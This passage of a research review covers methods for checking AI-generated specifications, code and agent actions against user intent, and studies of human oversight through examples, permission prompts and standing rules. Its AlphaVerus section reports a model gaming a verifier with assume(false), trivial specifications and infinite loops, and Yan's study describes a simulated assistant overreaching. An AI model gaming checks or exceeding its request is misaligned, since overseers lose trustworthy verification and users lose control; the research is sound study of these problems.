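### How many alarms would be real

Claimcheck's error rates on Dafny are much lower: a miss rate of 5.5% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. About half of the Dafny pairs are unfaithful, though, and a good model would make far fewer mistakes than that. If p is the share of actions that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

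p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

For 1,000 actions, this gives:

| Share of actions that are wrong | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Share of passed actions that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 472.5 | 41.5 | 92% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 94.5 | 74.7 | 56% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 82.2 | 10% | 0.06% |

If 1% of actions are wrong, about one in ten alarms would be a real error. For nine in ten alarms to be real at that error rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.3% to about 0.1%. A checker with claimcheck's rates would be more useful for choosing which actions to review closely than for blocking them automatically.

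The calculation also assumes that the two rates would stay the same in ordinary use. Both rates come from short textbook contracts, whereas a description of a long program has to leave things out, and any omission could hide a mismatch. The false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because it comes from only about 15 rejections among 180 faithful contracts.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In claimcheck's benchmark, simple negations make up 92% of the unfaithful Isabelle pairs and 83% of the Rocq pairs, and Amster and colleagues call negation the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch. The Dafny errors are more varied, but people designed them too. One part of *FaithformBench* (2026) instead collects Lean statements and proofs that four translation models produced for individual steps of mathematical reasoning, so the models made its errors themselves.

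Even a perfect comparison would check only the request, so it could not tell which reading of "remove duplicates" the user had in mind.

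## Experiments that run extracted specifications against tests

Developers can have a model turn the request into a specification and check the code against it by machine, instead of asking a judge to compare two texts. A computer can check the simplest specifications, such as tests and postconditions in Python, by running the program. A contract in a language such as Dafny can include phrases like "for all integers", which no program can check case by case, so a verifier has to prove that the code satisfies it. The most complete specifications that Lahiri describes are written in specialised languages and define the behaviour fully enough for a compiler to generate the code. In the 3DGen project, for example, models translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into such a language, and a compiler produced the code that reads those formats.

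Provers rarely make mistakes when checking code against a specification. Judging whether the specification is good is harder, but researchers have found ways to test this before any code exists.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects wrong behaviour. As a checker, an unsound specification raises false alarms and an incomplete one misses errors. (Many researchers, including the team behind *VERINA*, use the two words the other way round.)

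Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both properties with nothing but input-output pairs. Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o, and let T′ be the same inputs with altered outputs o′. For a specification φ:

- φ is sound on T if φ(i, o) is true for every pair in T.
- The completeness of φ is the share of pairs in T′ for which φ(i, o′) is false.

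Suppose a model specifies sorting as "the output is in ascending order". The table shows tests of this specification, and of a version that adds "and contains the same numbers, each the same number of times", on the input [3,1,2].

| Output | Correct? | "Ascending order" | With "same numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [1,2] | no | accepts | rejects |
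| [1,2,3,3] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [1,3,2] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2,1,3] | no | rejects | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test, but the short one has a completeness of 2/5. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the short version for every input, so a prover would certify that program as a correct sorting function.

Specifications can also be too strict. If the model had written "each number is larger than the one before", the specification would wrongly reject [1,2,2] as the sorted form of [2,1,2]. The test in the table would not reveal this, because its input has no repeated numbers.

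A *vacuous* specification accepts everything, so it is perfectly sound but has a completeness of zero. A contradictory specification rejects everything, so its completeness is 100%, but no program can satisfy it.

### A weak specification that experts rated strong

Lahiri tried the method on Dafny specifications from an earlier project, whose researchers had labelled each one by hand as wrong, weak or strong. One task was to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 had written two postconditions for it. One forbids repeats in the result, and the other is:

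∀x. x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

The specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. The researchers had labelled it strong, but it doesn't require every element the arrays share to be in the result, so the empty list satisfies it. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct result is [4,5], but the specification also accepts [4] and [5]. It scored 0.6 for completeness. Replacing the implication ⇒ with an equivalence ⇔ fixes the specification.

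Dafny cannot simply run a formula that contains "for all x". Lahiri therefore replaces the function's body with fixed values from a test and uses the verifier to try to prove the postconditions for those values. He then changes the output and expects the proof to fail. A failed proof is normally inconclusive, but here it is stronger evidence that the postconditions rule out the wrong output, because the verifier has just proved the same formula for the correct output and only one value has changed.

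With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labeled strong scored above 0.66 and those labeled weak scored below. Two other exceptions had the same kind of flaw as the shared-elements task. One specification, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could satisfy it by returning a billion. The method also exposed mistakes in the tests. For example, a correct specification rejected a test in which someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

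The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications, partly because its parser is simple and partly because some proofs are difficult even for fixed values. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, the verifier has to check every smaller number as a possible divisor. The agreement with human labels may therefore not extend to more complicated specifications.

### Catching bugs with postconditions

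*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) introduced nl2postcond, which prompts a model to write a postcondition in the program's own language. The researchers tested it on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The postconditions distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one for 64 bugs, about one in eight. According to Lahiri, Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's past runs, had missed some of these bugs.

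A newer system, *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), builds the specification in stages and checks each one. In its example puzzle, some cells of a grid contain walls, and a bomb destroys every wall in its row and column. The program must decide whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it. Expecto has a model write a top-level formula with two parts still undefined: whether a position is valid, and whether a bomb there destroys every wall. The model then defines each part in turn.

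Suppose the model defines a valid position (x, y) in an n-by-m grid as 0 ≤ x < n and 0 ≤ y < m. In the puzzle's example, the grid has a single cell and the answer is position (1, 1). The formula requires 0 ≤ 1 < 1, which is false no matter how the model defines the other part. A solver can therefore reject the definition at once, and the model tries again, counting from 1.

Lee and Heo compared Expecto with two nl2postcond prompts, one asking for a detailed postcondition and the other for a simple one. All three used GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks came from HumanEval+ (164 short programming tasks), APPS (127 harder ones) and Defects4J (501 Java methods).

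| Tasks | Method | Sound and complete | Sound only (too weak) | Complete only (too strict) | Neither |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval+ | Expecto | 103 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| HumanEval+ | nl2postcond, detailed | 86 | 14 | 17 | 47 |
| HumanEval+ | nl2postcond, simple | 83 | 53 | 16 | 12 |
| APPS | Expecto | 59 | 51 | 11 | 6 |
| APPS | nl2postcond, detailed | 24 | 17 | 61 | 25 |
| APPS | nl2postcond, simple | 21 | 62 | 26 | 18 |
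| Defects4J | Expecto | 42 | 401 | 24 | 34 |
| Defects4J | nl2postcond, detailed | 6 | 224 | 53 | 218 |
| Defects4J | nl2postcond, simple | 14 | 220 | 95 | 172 |

Expecto did best on all three benchmarks. It got 59 APPS tasks right when it used three examples per task for checking, and 40 without them. It makes about 27 model calls per APPS task, compared with 3 or 4 for a version that writes the whole specification at once.

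Most of Expecto's remaining failures are specifications that are too weak, because it starts with a specification that accepts everything and adds conditions. On Defects4J, 401 of its 501 specifications accepted all correct behaviour but failed to catch the bug. One nl2postcond assertion was also very weak. For a puzzle about whether two squares overlap, it required only that the answer be "YES" or "NO".

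The figures for HumanEval+ and APPS are probably too favourable, because the wrong outputs were easy to reject. Lee and Heo created them by pairing each input with the correct outputs of other inputs, and they counted a specification as complete if it rejected more than half. The weak specification for shared elements would have counted as complete. Its three original tests have the correct results [4,5], [3,4] and [13,14]. Each result contains a number missing from at least one array in each of the other two tests, so the specification rejects all six swapped results. It wrongly accepts only near misses such as [4].

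Faulty programs are a more realistic source of wrong behaviour. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked models to insert assertions at important points inside correct programs. They then ran the assertions on the originals, where they should hold, and on versions with a one-line bug, where they should fail. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for soundness but only 0.26 for completeness. In a program that merges overlapping intervals, for example, a useful assertion would check that the list is sorted by starting point, but a model might instead check that its length is at least zero, which is always true. Training on assertions that had passed both checks raised completeness considerably.

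### Full contracts and their preconditions

A full contract also has a *precondition*, which states which inputs the program must handle. Errors in a precondition have the opposite effect to errors in a postcondition. *VERINA* gives the example of removing the element at position k, counting from 0, from an array of n elements. The correct precondition is k < n. If a model writes k < n − 1, the contract no longer covers the last element, and a program that crashes there can still pass the verifier. If it writes k < n + 1, the contract includes a position past the end of the array, so a correct program may fail.

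*VERINA* has 189 Lean tasks, each typically with 5 correct test cases and 12 incorrect ones. Its evaluator first tries to prove that the model's specification and the human-written one are equivalent. If it finds no proof, it looks for a test case on which they differ. Unlike in CLEVER, a correct specification can therefore get credit even when the proof is too hard to find.

OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model in the 2025 experiments, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. Models wrote better code when they were shown the correct specification, but seeing the correct code improved their specifications little. Newer agents have done much better on CLEVER, so the proof rate is out of date.

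*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that takes its wrong answers from real programs. Its 581 tasks are built from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input they expect to break it. The site records whether the input was valid and whether the program's output was correct. Agarwal and colleagues used these records and the site's own tests to check contracts that models wrote for Verus, a Rust verifier. They also extended Verus to run a contract on specific values when it could not settle the case by proof.

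They explain the four kinds of test with a simple search task. The input is a sorted array and a number, and the output is the first position of that number, or −1 if it is absent.

| Flaw in the contract | Test that exposes it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the last | It rejects the valid array [10,20,20,20,30] | A program that mishandles repeats can pass the verifier |
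| The precondition doesn't require a sorted array | It accepts [3,2,3] | An ordinary binary search fails, because it relies on sorting |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 when the number is absent | A correct program fails |
| The postcondition accepts any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, though the first is 1 | A program that returns any match can pass |

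Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, and saw three examples of correct behaviour. A contract counted as correct only if it passed every test, including the hidden ones.

| Model | Accepts all correct cases | Also rejects all wrong cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
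| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Testing with only correct examples would have overstated GPT-5.3 Codex's score by 19 points. The last three models' low scores partly reflect trouble writing Verus, since many of their contracts did not compile.

The models often understood the problem even when their contract was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty contract and each input had only one correct output. The model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. Writing a faithful specification therefore seems to be a separate skill from writing correct code.

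GPT-5.3 Codex also judged its own contracts. Of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, it passed 49 (26%). This is good evidence that running a contract catches errors that a judge overlooks. It doesn't show which method is better overall, because the sample contains only errors that the tests found, and a judge might catch others that no test covers. A model that hadn't written the contracts might also have missed fewer errors.

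### Why a reward for verified code weakens specifications

Suppose a model writes both the specification and the code, and gets a reward whenever the verifier passes the pair. If one specification implies another, weaker one, every program that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Weakening a specification therefore never rules out a program that would have earned the reward, and it usually lets more programs pass. Unless something else penalises weak specifications, training will tend to favour those that require little.

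Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, saw this happen even without training. Their system uses Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. Translations that pass the verifier become examples in later prompts, which improves the model from one round to the next but can also spread bad examples.

In a run on 100 programs without any further filter, one translation included the statement `assume(false)`. Programmers use it temporarily while debugging a proof. It tells the verifier to take a falsehood as given, and since anything follows from a falsehood, every program then passes. Before long, the model was using it in all its translations. When the researchers blocked the statement, the model turned to trivial specifications and to a debugging option that permits infinite loops. (A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer.)

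The full system therefore has three filters. The simplest looks for known tricks such as `assume(false)`. Another has a model compare the translation with the Dafny original. The third searches for trivial programs that satisfy the specification:

1. A model receives the specification and tries to write the simplest code that will pass, such as a function that always returns an empty array. It makes 32 attempts.
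2. The verifier checks each attempt.
3. If a trivial program passes, the system discards the translation and keeps the trick as an example for later searches.

This search would expose the specifications for sorting and for shared elements as weak, because an empty list satisfies both. Over the project, the system kept 247 translations and collected 579 pairs, each consisting of a weak specification and a trivial program that satisfied it.

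The search needs neither tests nor a reference answer, so developers could also use it on new requests. But it finds only specifications that a trivial program can satisfy. It would probably miss the contract that accepts any position of a number in a sorted array, because a program has to look for the number to satisfy it. Comparison with a Dafny original would catch some of the specifications that the search misses, but a new request has no original. *VERINA* avoids the problem in its end-to-end test by requiring a proof that the code satisfies the human-written specification, which the model cannot weaken.

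### A query language meant for users to read

None of these tests can replace the user's judgment about a new request, and few users can read Dafny or Verus. Councilman and colleagues therefore designed a *formal query language* for Ansible that looks like English but has an exact meaning. A query is a series of commands, each with a verb, an object and some details:

- `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`
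- `copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

The word "remote" makes clear which machine a file is on. The second query is harder to read because "glob" is programmers' jargon for a file name pattern.

Showing users tests to approve would be difficult in this field because even an obvious test can be wrong. For example, running `import numpy` in Python to check whether the numpy package is installed can succeed without the package if the current folder contains a file called numpy.py.

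The researchers' tool, Astrogator, translates both the query and the Ansible program into a small language that describes changes to a machine. It then works out what each would do from any starting state. The program passes if it performs every action in the query, even if it also performs extra actions or relies on assumptions, such as the existence of a certain user account. Astrogator can list these extra actions and assumptions so that the user can object.

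To test it, Councilman and colleagues had six models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks. They ran the programs on virtual machines to find out which were right, and compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts:

| | Wrong programs | Right programs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astrogator passes | 70 | 277 | 347 |
| Astrogator rejects | 856 | 57 | 913 |
| Total | 926 | 334 | 1,260 |

The check passed 7.6% of the incorrect programs and rejected 17.1% of the correct ones. Correct programs made up 27% of the full set and 80% of those that passed.

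One task accounts for 49 of the 70 misses. The request was to copy a file to a new location, and the user meant a copy on the remote machine. All 60 programs for this task failed, and most sent the file from the controlling machine instead. Astrogator passed them because the result would be right if the controlling machine happened to hold an identical file. On the other 20 tasks, the miss rate was 2.4%. Astrogator's output mentions the assumption about the file, so a user who read it might have caught the error, but the experiment counted a program as passed regardless of the assumptions listed.

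Another seven misses occurred because programs were free to perform extra actions. Four programs overwrote any existing file when they should have created a file only if none existed. The other three restarted the machine even when there was no need. Councilman and colleagues suggest treating "if the file does not exist, create it" as also meaning "otherwise, leave it alone".

Most of the false alarms occurred because Astrogator's knowledge base stores only one correct form of each fact. For example, Astrogator accepted the setting `LC_ALL=C` but rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works just as well.

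The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, so these rates assume that the query is right. In ordinary use, a model would write the query and the user would have to notice any mistake in it. The experiment had no users, so it did not measure how often they would notice such mistakes.

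## Studies of users who confirm, correct or restrict actions

Users are in principle the best checkers because only they know what they meant, but they can still fail to notice that an action does something else. Researchers have studied this by showing people small examples, step-by-step explanations and permission prompts, and by letting them set rules in advance. How well people did varied greatly.

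### Yes-or-no questions about small examples

TiCoder, the system mentioned earlier that asks users about tests, works in five steps, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe:

1. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
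3. It shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", which is for inputs that the function doesn't have to handle.
4. After a "yes", TiCoder discards the candidates that fail the test. After a "no", it discards those that pass.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times, then shows the remaining programs together with the approved tests.

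To choose a test t, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass it, G<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>, and those that fail it, G<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>, and computes

s(t) = min(|G<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>|, |G<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>|) / max(|G<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>|, |G<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>|)

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the candidates agree.

The earlier request to find the shared elements of two lists comes from an example dialogue by Lahiri. Suppose the model has written three programs (these programs and the last test are invented). Program A returns each shared number once. Program B returns every number in the first list that also appears in the second, including repeats. Program C repeats a number only as often as it appears in both lists.

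| Input lists | A | B | C | Proposed output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [2,3] | [2,3] | [2,3] | [2,3] | 0 |
| [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | [2] | [2,2] | [2,2] | [2,2] | 1/2 |
| [1,2,2] and [2,3] | [2] | [2,2] | [2] | [2,2] | 1/2 |

In Lahiri's dialogue, the user says "yes" to the test in the top row. This rules out none of these programs, but it gives the user a test to keep for later versions of the code. The user then says "no" to the middle test, which leaves only A. A user who wanted repeats would have said "yes", and TiCoder would have needed the bottom test to choose between B and C.

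This method fails if every candidate is based on the same misreading, as does comparing several translations of one request. The user might still reject an output with repeats, but no correct program would be left to return.

### How programmers answered

In the study by Fakhoury and colleagues, fifteen programmers each did three tasks. Each task had five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had introduced without being asked to. The programmers had to pick the correct program or say that there wasn't one. In one condition, they saw only the programs. In another, they first answered yes-or-no questions about two tests. In a third, they saw the inputs of the two tests and supplied the outputs themselves.

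| | Programs only | Yes or no | Supply the output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% is not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but neither significantly affected time.

When people answered the questions correctly, the list also shrank from five programs to three or four. This explains little of the gain, because a random pick would still be right only 25% to 33% of the time, up from 20%. The examples probably helped people understand the task. One participant who saw only programs was unsure what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was, and could ask a clear question only after making up an example.

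Supplying the correct output was harder for participants than recognising it. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Nobody was shown 3 as the proposed output, so it isn't clear how many people would have accepted it. Participants rejected wrong tests elsewhere, such as one that accepted "Hello_world" as a string of lowercase letters, but that mistake is easier to spot.

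If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

The study had only 15 participants, and nine came from academia, so they were less typical of working programmers than Lahiri's description of them as "professional developers" suggests. All participants received a written description of what the code should do, and an interviewer clarified it when they asked. The study therefore shows how well people check code against an intent that someone has explained to them. Users who haven't decided what they want may find the questions harder, or the examples may help them decide.

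Larger tests of TiCoder replace the user with a program that consults the benchmark's correct solution. In Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues' *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, one question raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model on the MBPP benchmark from 48% to 70%. With GPT-4-turbo, Fakhoury and colleagues measured a rise from 69.8% to 80.7% after one yes-or-no question, and to 83.9% when the simulated user supplied the output. The people in the study, however, did better with yes-or-no questions. Simulated users never make mistakes, so these tests favour questions whose answers give more information, even if real people find them harder.

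### Checking generated database queries

TiCoder's questions suit short functions with simple inputs. A database query may draw on thousands of rows, so its final result is often hard to judge. SQLucid, a tool for people who may not know SQL, therefore breaks the query into steps. It describes each step in English using fixed rules instead of a language model, so the description can't misstate the query as a model's back-translation can. Users can click a step to see the data it produces, hover over a name to find the column it refers to, and edit a description to change the query.

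In one example, a user wants to find the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022 and the airport with the most flights there. One step reads "Keep the records where month is January". The user changes this to "between January and March" and adds a step for the year. The user could not have spotted either mistake from the final answer, which is a single airport name.

*SQLucid* (2024) compares its tool with two others, DIY and MISP. DIY lets users use drop-down menus to correct the links between words in their question and parts of the query. MISP presents multiple-choice questions about ambiguities. All three tools used the same model. Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes with each tool to do eight tasks.

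| Tool | Tasks completed, of 8 | Share of completed tasks that were right |
|---|---:|---:|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% |

People accepted a wrong query in 44% of the tasks they finished with MISP, compared with 15% of those they finished with SQLucid. People who had never used SQL got 5.4 tasks right with SQLucid, almost as many as the five experts, who got 5.9.

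The 85% leaves out tasks that people skipped or didn't reach. Across all eight tasks, SQLucid's users got about 70% right. The version of MISP in the study gave users no explanation of the query, so they could answer a clarifying question without learning about other errors. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that clarifying questions are useless.

Checking generated SQL can be difficult even for people who know the language. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared SQL users who worked with a language model to others who wrote queries in Snowflake, a commercial database platform. The language-model group mostly checked what the model had written, while the Snowflake group explored the database and wrote SQL from scratch. The language-model group spent about 31% less time per query but got only 55 of 120 queries right, compared with 77 of 120 for the Snowflake group.

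This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and a single session produced 11 of the 65 wrong answers. The grades come from BIRD's reference queries, many of which are wrong. But when three language models graded the answers instead, there was still no gain in accuracy from the model. Exploring the database plausibly helped people notice things they would miss when reading a finished query.

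### Editing formulas and judging behaviour

Engineers often write requirements about time, such as when an autopilot must pull up, in *temporal logic*. In this notation, G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". Few people can reliably read a long formula of this kind.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that translates a sentence into a formula piece by piece and shows which phrase produced which part. In one example, the tool translated "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" as G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The intended formula was G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b either immediately or one step later. Changing the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" to b ∨ X b corrected the whole formula.

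Five experts wrote 36 difficult sentences and the formulas they meant by them. The tool translated 16 correctly at first, and correcting pieces of the translations raised the total to 31. The researchers appear to have made these corrections themselves, with the intended formulas to compare against. The result shows that editing pieces can repair a formula, but it doesn't show whether users would notice the error. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a tool that instead shows the model's interpretation as a diagram, in which an engineer can change "eventually" to "next" without retyping the formula. Experts found errors in 13 of the tool's first 112 formulas for industrial requirements.

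*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool from Stanford and NASA researchers that has users judge examples of behaviour instead of formulas. A model splits a requirement into parts and writes several versions of each part in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning. ARTEMIS then finds *distinguishing traces*, short sequences of events that some versions allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

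In their main example, an aircraft that exceeds its sensor limits must "latch an autopilot pullup". The model might read this as pulling up immediately, at the next step or eventually. These two traces are enough to choose between those three readings:

| Trace | "Immediately" | "At the next step" | "Eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, on, on, … | forbids | allows | allows |
| off, off, on, … | forbids | forbids | allows |

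A user who accepts the top trace and rejects the bottom one wants the pull-up at the next step. The traces show only the pull-up because ARTEMIS handles the sensor limits and other conditions separately.

Like TiCoder, ARTEMIS looks for questions that eliminate about half of the candidates whatever the answer. The number of questions therefore grows roughly with log₂ n, where n is the number of candidates. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares two candidates at a time and can need up to n − 1 questions. Across the requirements that Mendoza and colleagues tested, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces and LTLTalk at most 93.

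Here too, the users were simulated. The researchers used an expert's formula to answer every question correctly, and they made sure that the list included at least one correct candidate. Without that help, the model failed to produce an acceptable formula within 1,000 attempts for 14% of the requirements.

Human error would matter a lot, because each wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. If a person judged 95% of traces correctly and the mistakes were independent, they would have a 57% chance of judging 11 traces correctly (0.95<sup>11</sup>) and an 81% chance of judging four correctly. Asking fewer questions therefore reduces the risk of error as well as the effort, though a practical tool would also need to let users change their answers.

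### Clarifying questions and stated assumptions

A system can also ask an open question before it acts, or state what it has assumed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that agents sometimes have to ask, because the missing information depends on the user's circumstances and no model can infer it from the request. They cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%, though the typical benefit is probably smaller.

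Several tools that translate requests into queries or code now include such steps. *Query Carefully* (2025) describes a tool that tells users of a medical research database why it can't answer a question and suggests how to improve it. This is useful when the database doesn't hold the information, since a model that always writes a query would return something else. *The Power of Reframing* describes a tool that has a model restate a user's definition in several ways and writes code for each version. The tool then searches for traces on which the versions disagree and explains the alternatives in words.

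There is less evidence that people read and correct stated assumptions. Astrogator can list its assumptions, for example, but its test involved no users. A statement such as "assuming the file is already on the remote machine" helps only if the user notices it and knows whether it is true. A question is harder to overlook but interrupts the user, so systems need to choose carefully what to ask about.

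### Approving commands one at a time

Most agents instead ask for permission just before they act. Wang and colleagues found such prompts in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined in April 2026. The user then has to spot a harmful command among many routine ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The study changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did no damage.

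Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Claude Code's approval checker, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

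Adding the testers' judgments to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. However, people might review prompts more carefully if auto mode had already removed most of the routine ones.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Fatigue can't be the main reason the overall rate was low, because testers missed most of the commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may have paid little attention because nothing of theirs was at risk.

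The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people were consistently careful. It also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which matters because a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. People working on their own projects would probably be more careful than these testers, but how much more is unknown.

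Even so, such a low catch rate weakens one of Wang and colleagues' arguments for human approval. They take its wide use in industry as evidence that people are a more reliable safeguard than models. Companies might instead have adopted approval prompts because they are easy to build and leave the decision with the user. Wang and colleagues are right that only the user can supply a missing intention, but that doesn't mean users reliably notice when a command conflicts with what they intended. The paper acknowledges that frequent prompts can turn users into "OK-button machines".

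### Rules set in advance

If people get tired of prompts, letting them decide once in advance seems a natural solution. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a trip to the airport and other everyday matters. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other 7 were *overreach*, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three designs:

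- With per-action approval, the person allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- With automatic review, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the person.
- With standing rules, the person first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

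| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions, they blocked 20 points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

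The rules blocked few overreach actions because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133 (67%). Participants using the other two designs each saw all 7 overreach actions. They approved 40% with per-action approval and 46% with automatic review.

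These approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for a category saw no prompts for it. When every "never" is counted as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, 60% of overreach still went ahead under standing rules, so this selection can't explain the overall result. Yan's study can't establish why people approved more after choosing "ask". One guess is that setting the rules made them feel protected.

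A "never" rule for private information would have blocked overreach without affecting the assigned tasks, because both actions in that category, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. If all of them had, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%. But participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. The other three categories included both necessary actions and overreach, and "never" would have blocked both.

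In Yan's study, "automatic review" meant that a model could allow an action or refer it to the person, but couldn't block it. The model correctly referred all 7 overreach actions, and people then approved almost half of them. Claude Code's auto mode is different because it can block an action itself.

Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake, because an action can go beyond the request and still match the user's intent. Between 84% and 100% of the people who saw a prompt to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many users might welcome such a call. The day was simulated, so participants had no real intentions or money at stake. The result is more worrying for actions such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, which 21% approved with per-action approval and 48% approved when an "ask" rule referred it to them.

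Standing rules also need software to categorize tools. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the user study but separately tested a language model on this task. With a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the share of covered tools that could run without review to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This safeguard also depends on how well people answer prompts.

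### Examples compared with permission prompts

People did best in these studies when they judged a concrete example or the result of a step, and worst when they approved technical commands. The studies also differed in how often there was a problem for users to find.

| Study | What people judged | How common problems were | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Two examples, then a few programs | 4 of the 5 programs were wrong | 84% judged correctly |
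| *SQLucid* | Steps in English, with their data | About half of the initial queries were wrong | 85% of completed tasks right |
| Yan, per-action approval | Actions described in plain language | 7 of 18 actions were overreach | 60% of overreach blocked |
| Anthropic | Commands | One planted command per session | 13.6% of planted commands blocked |

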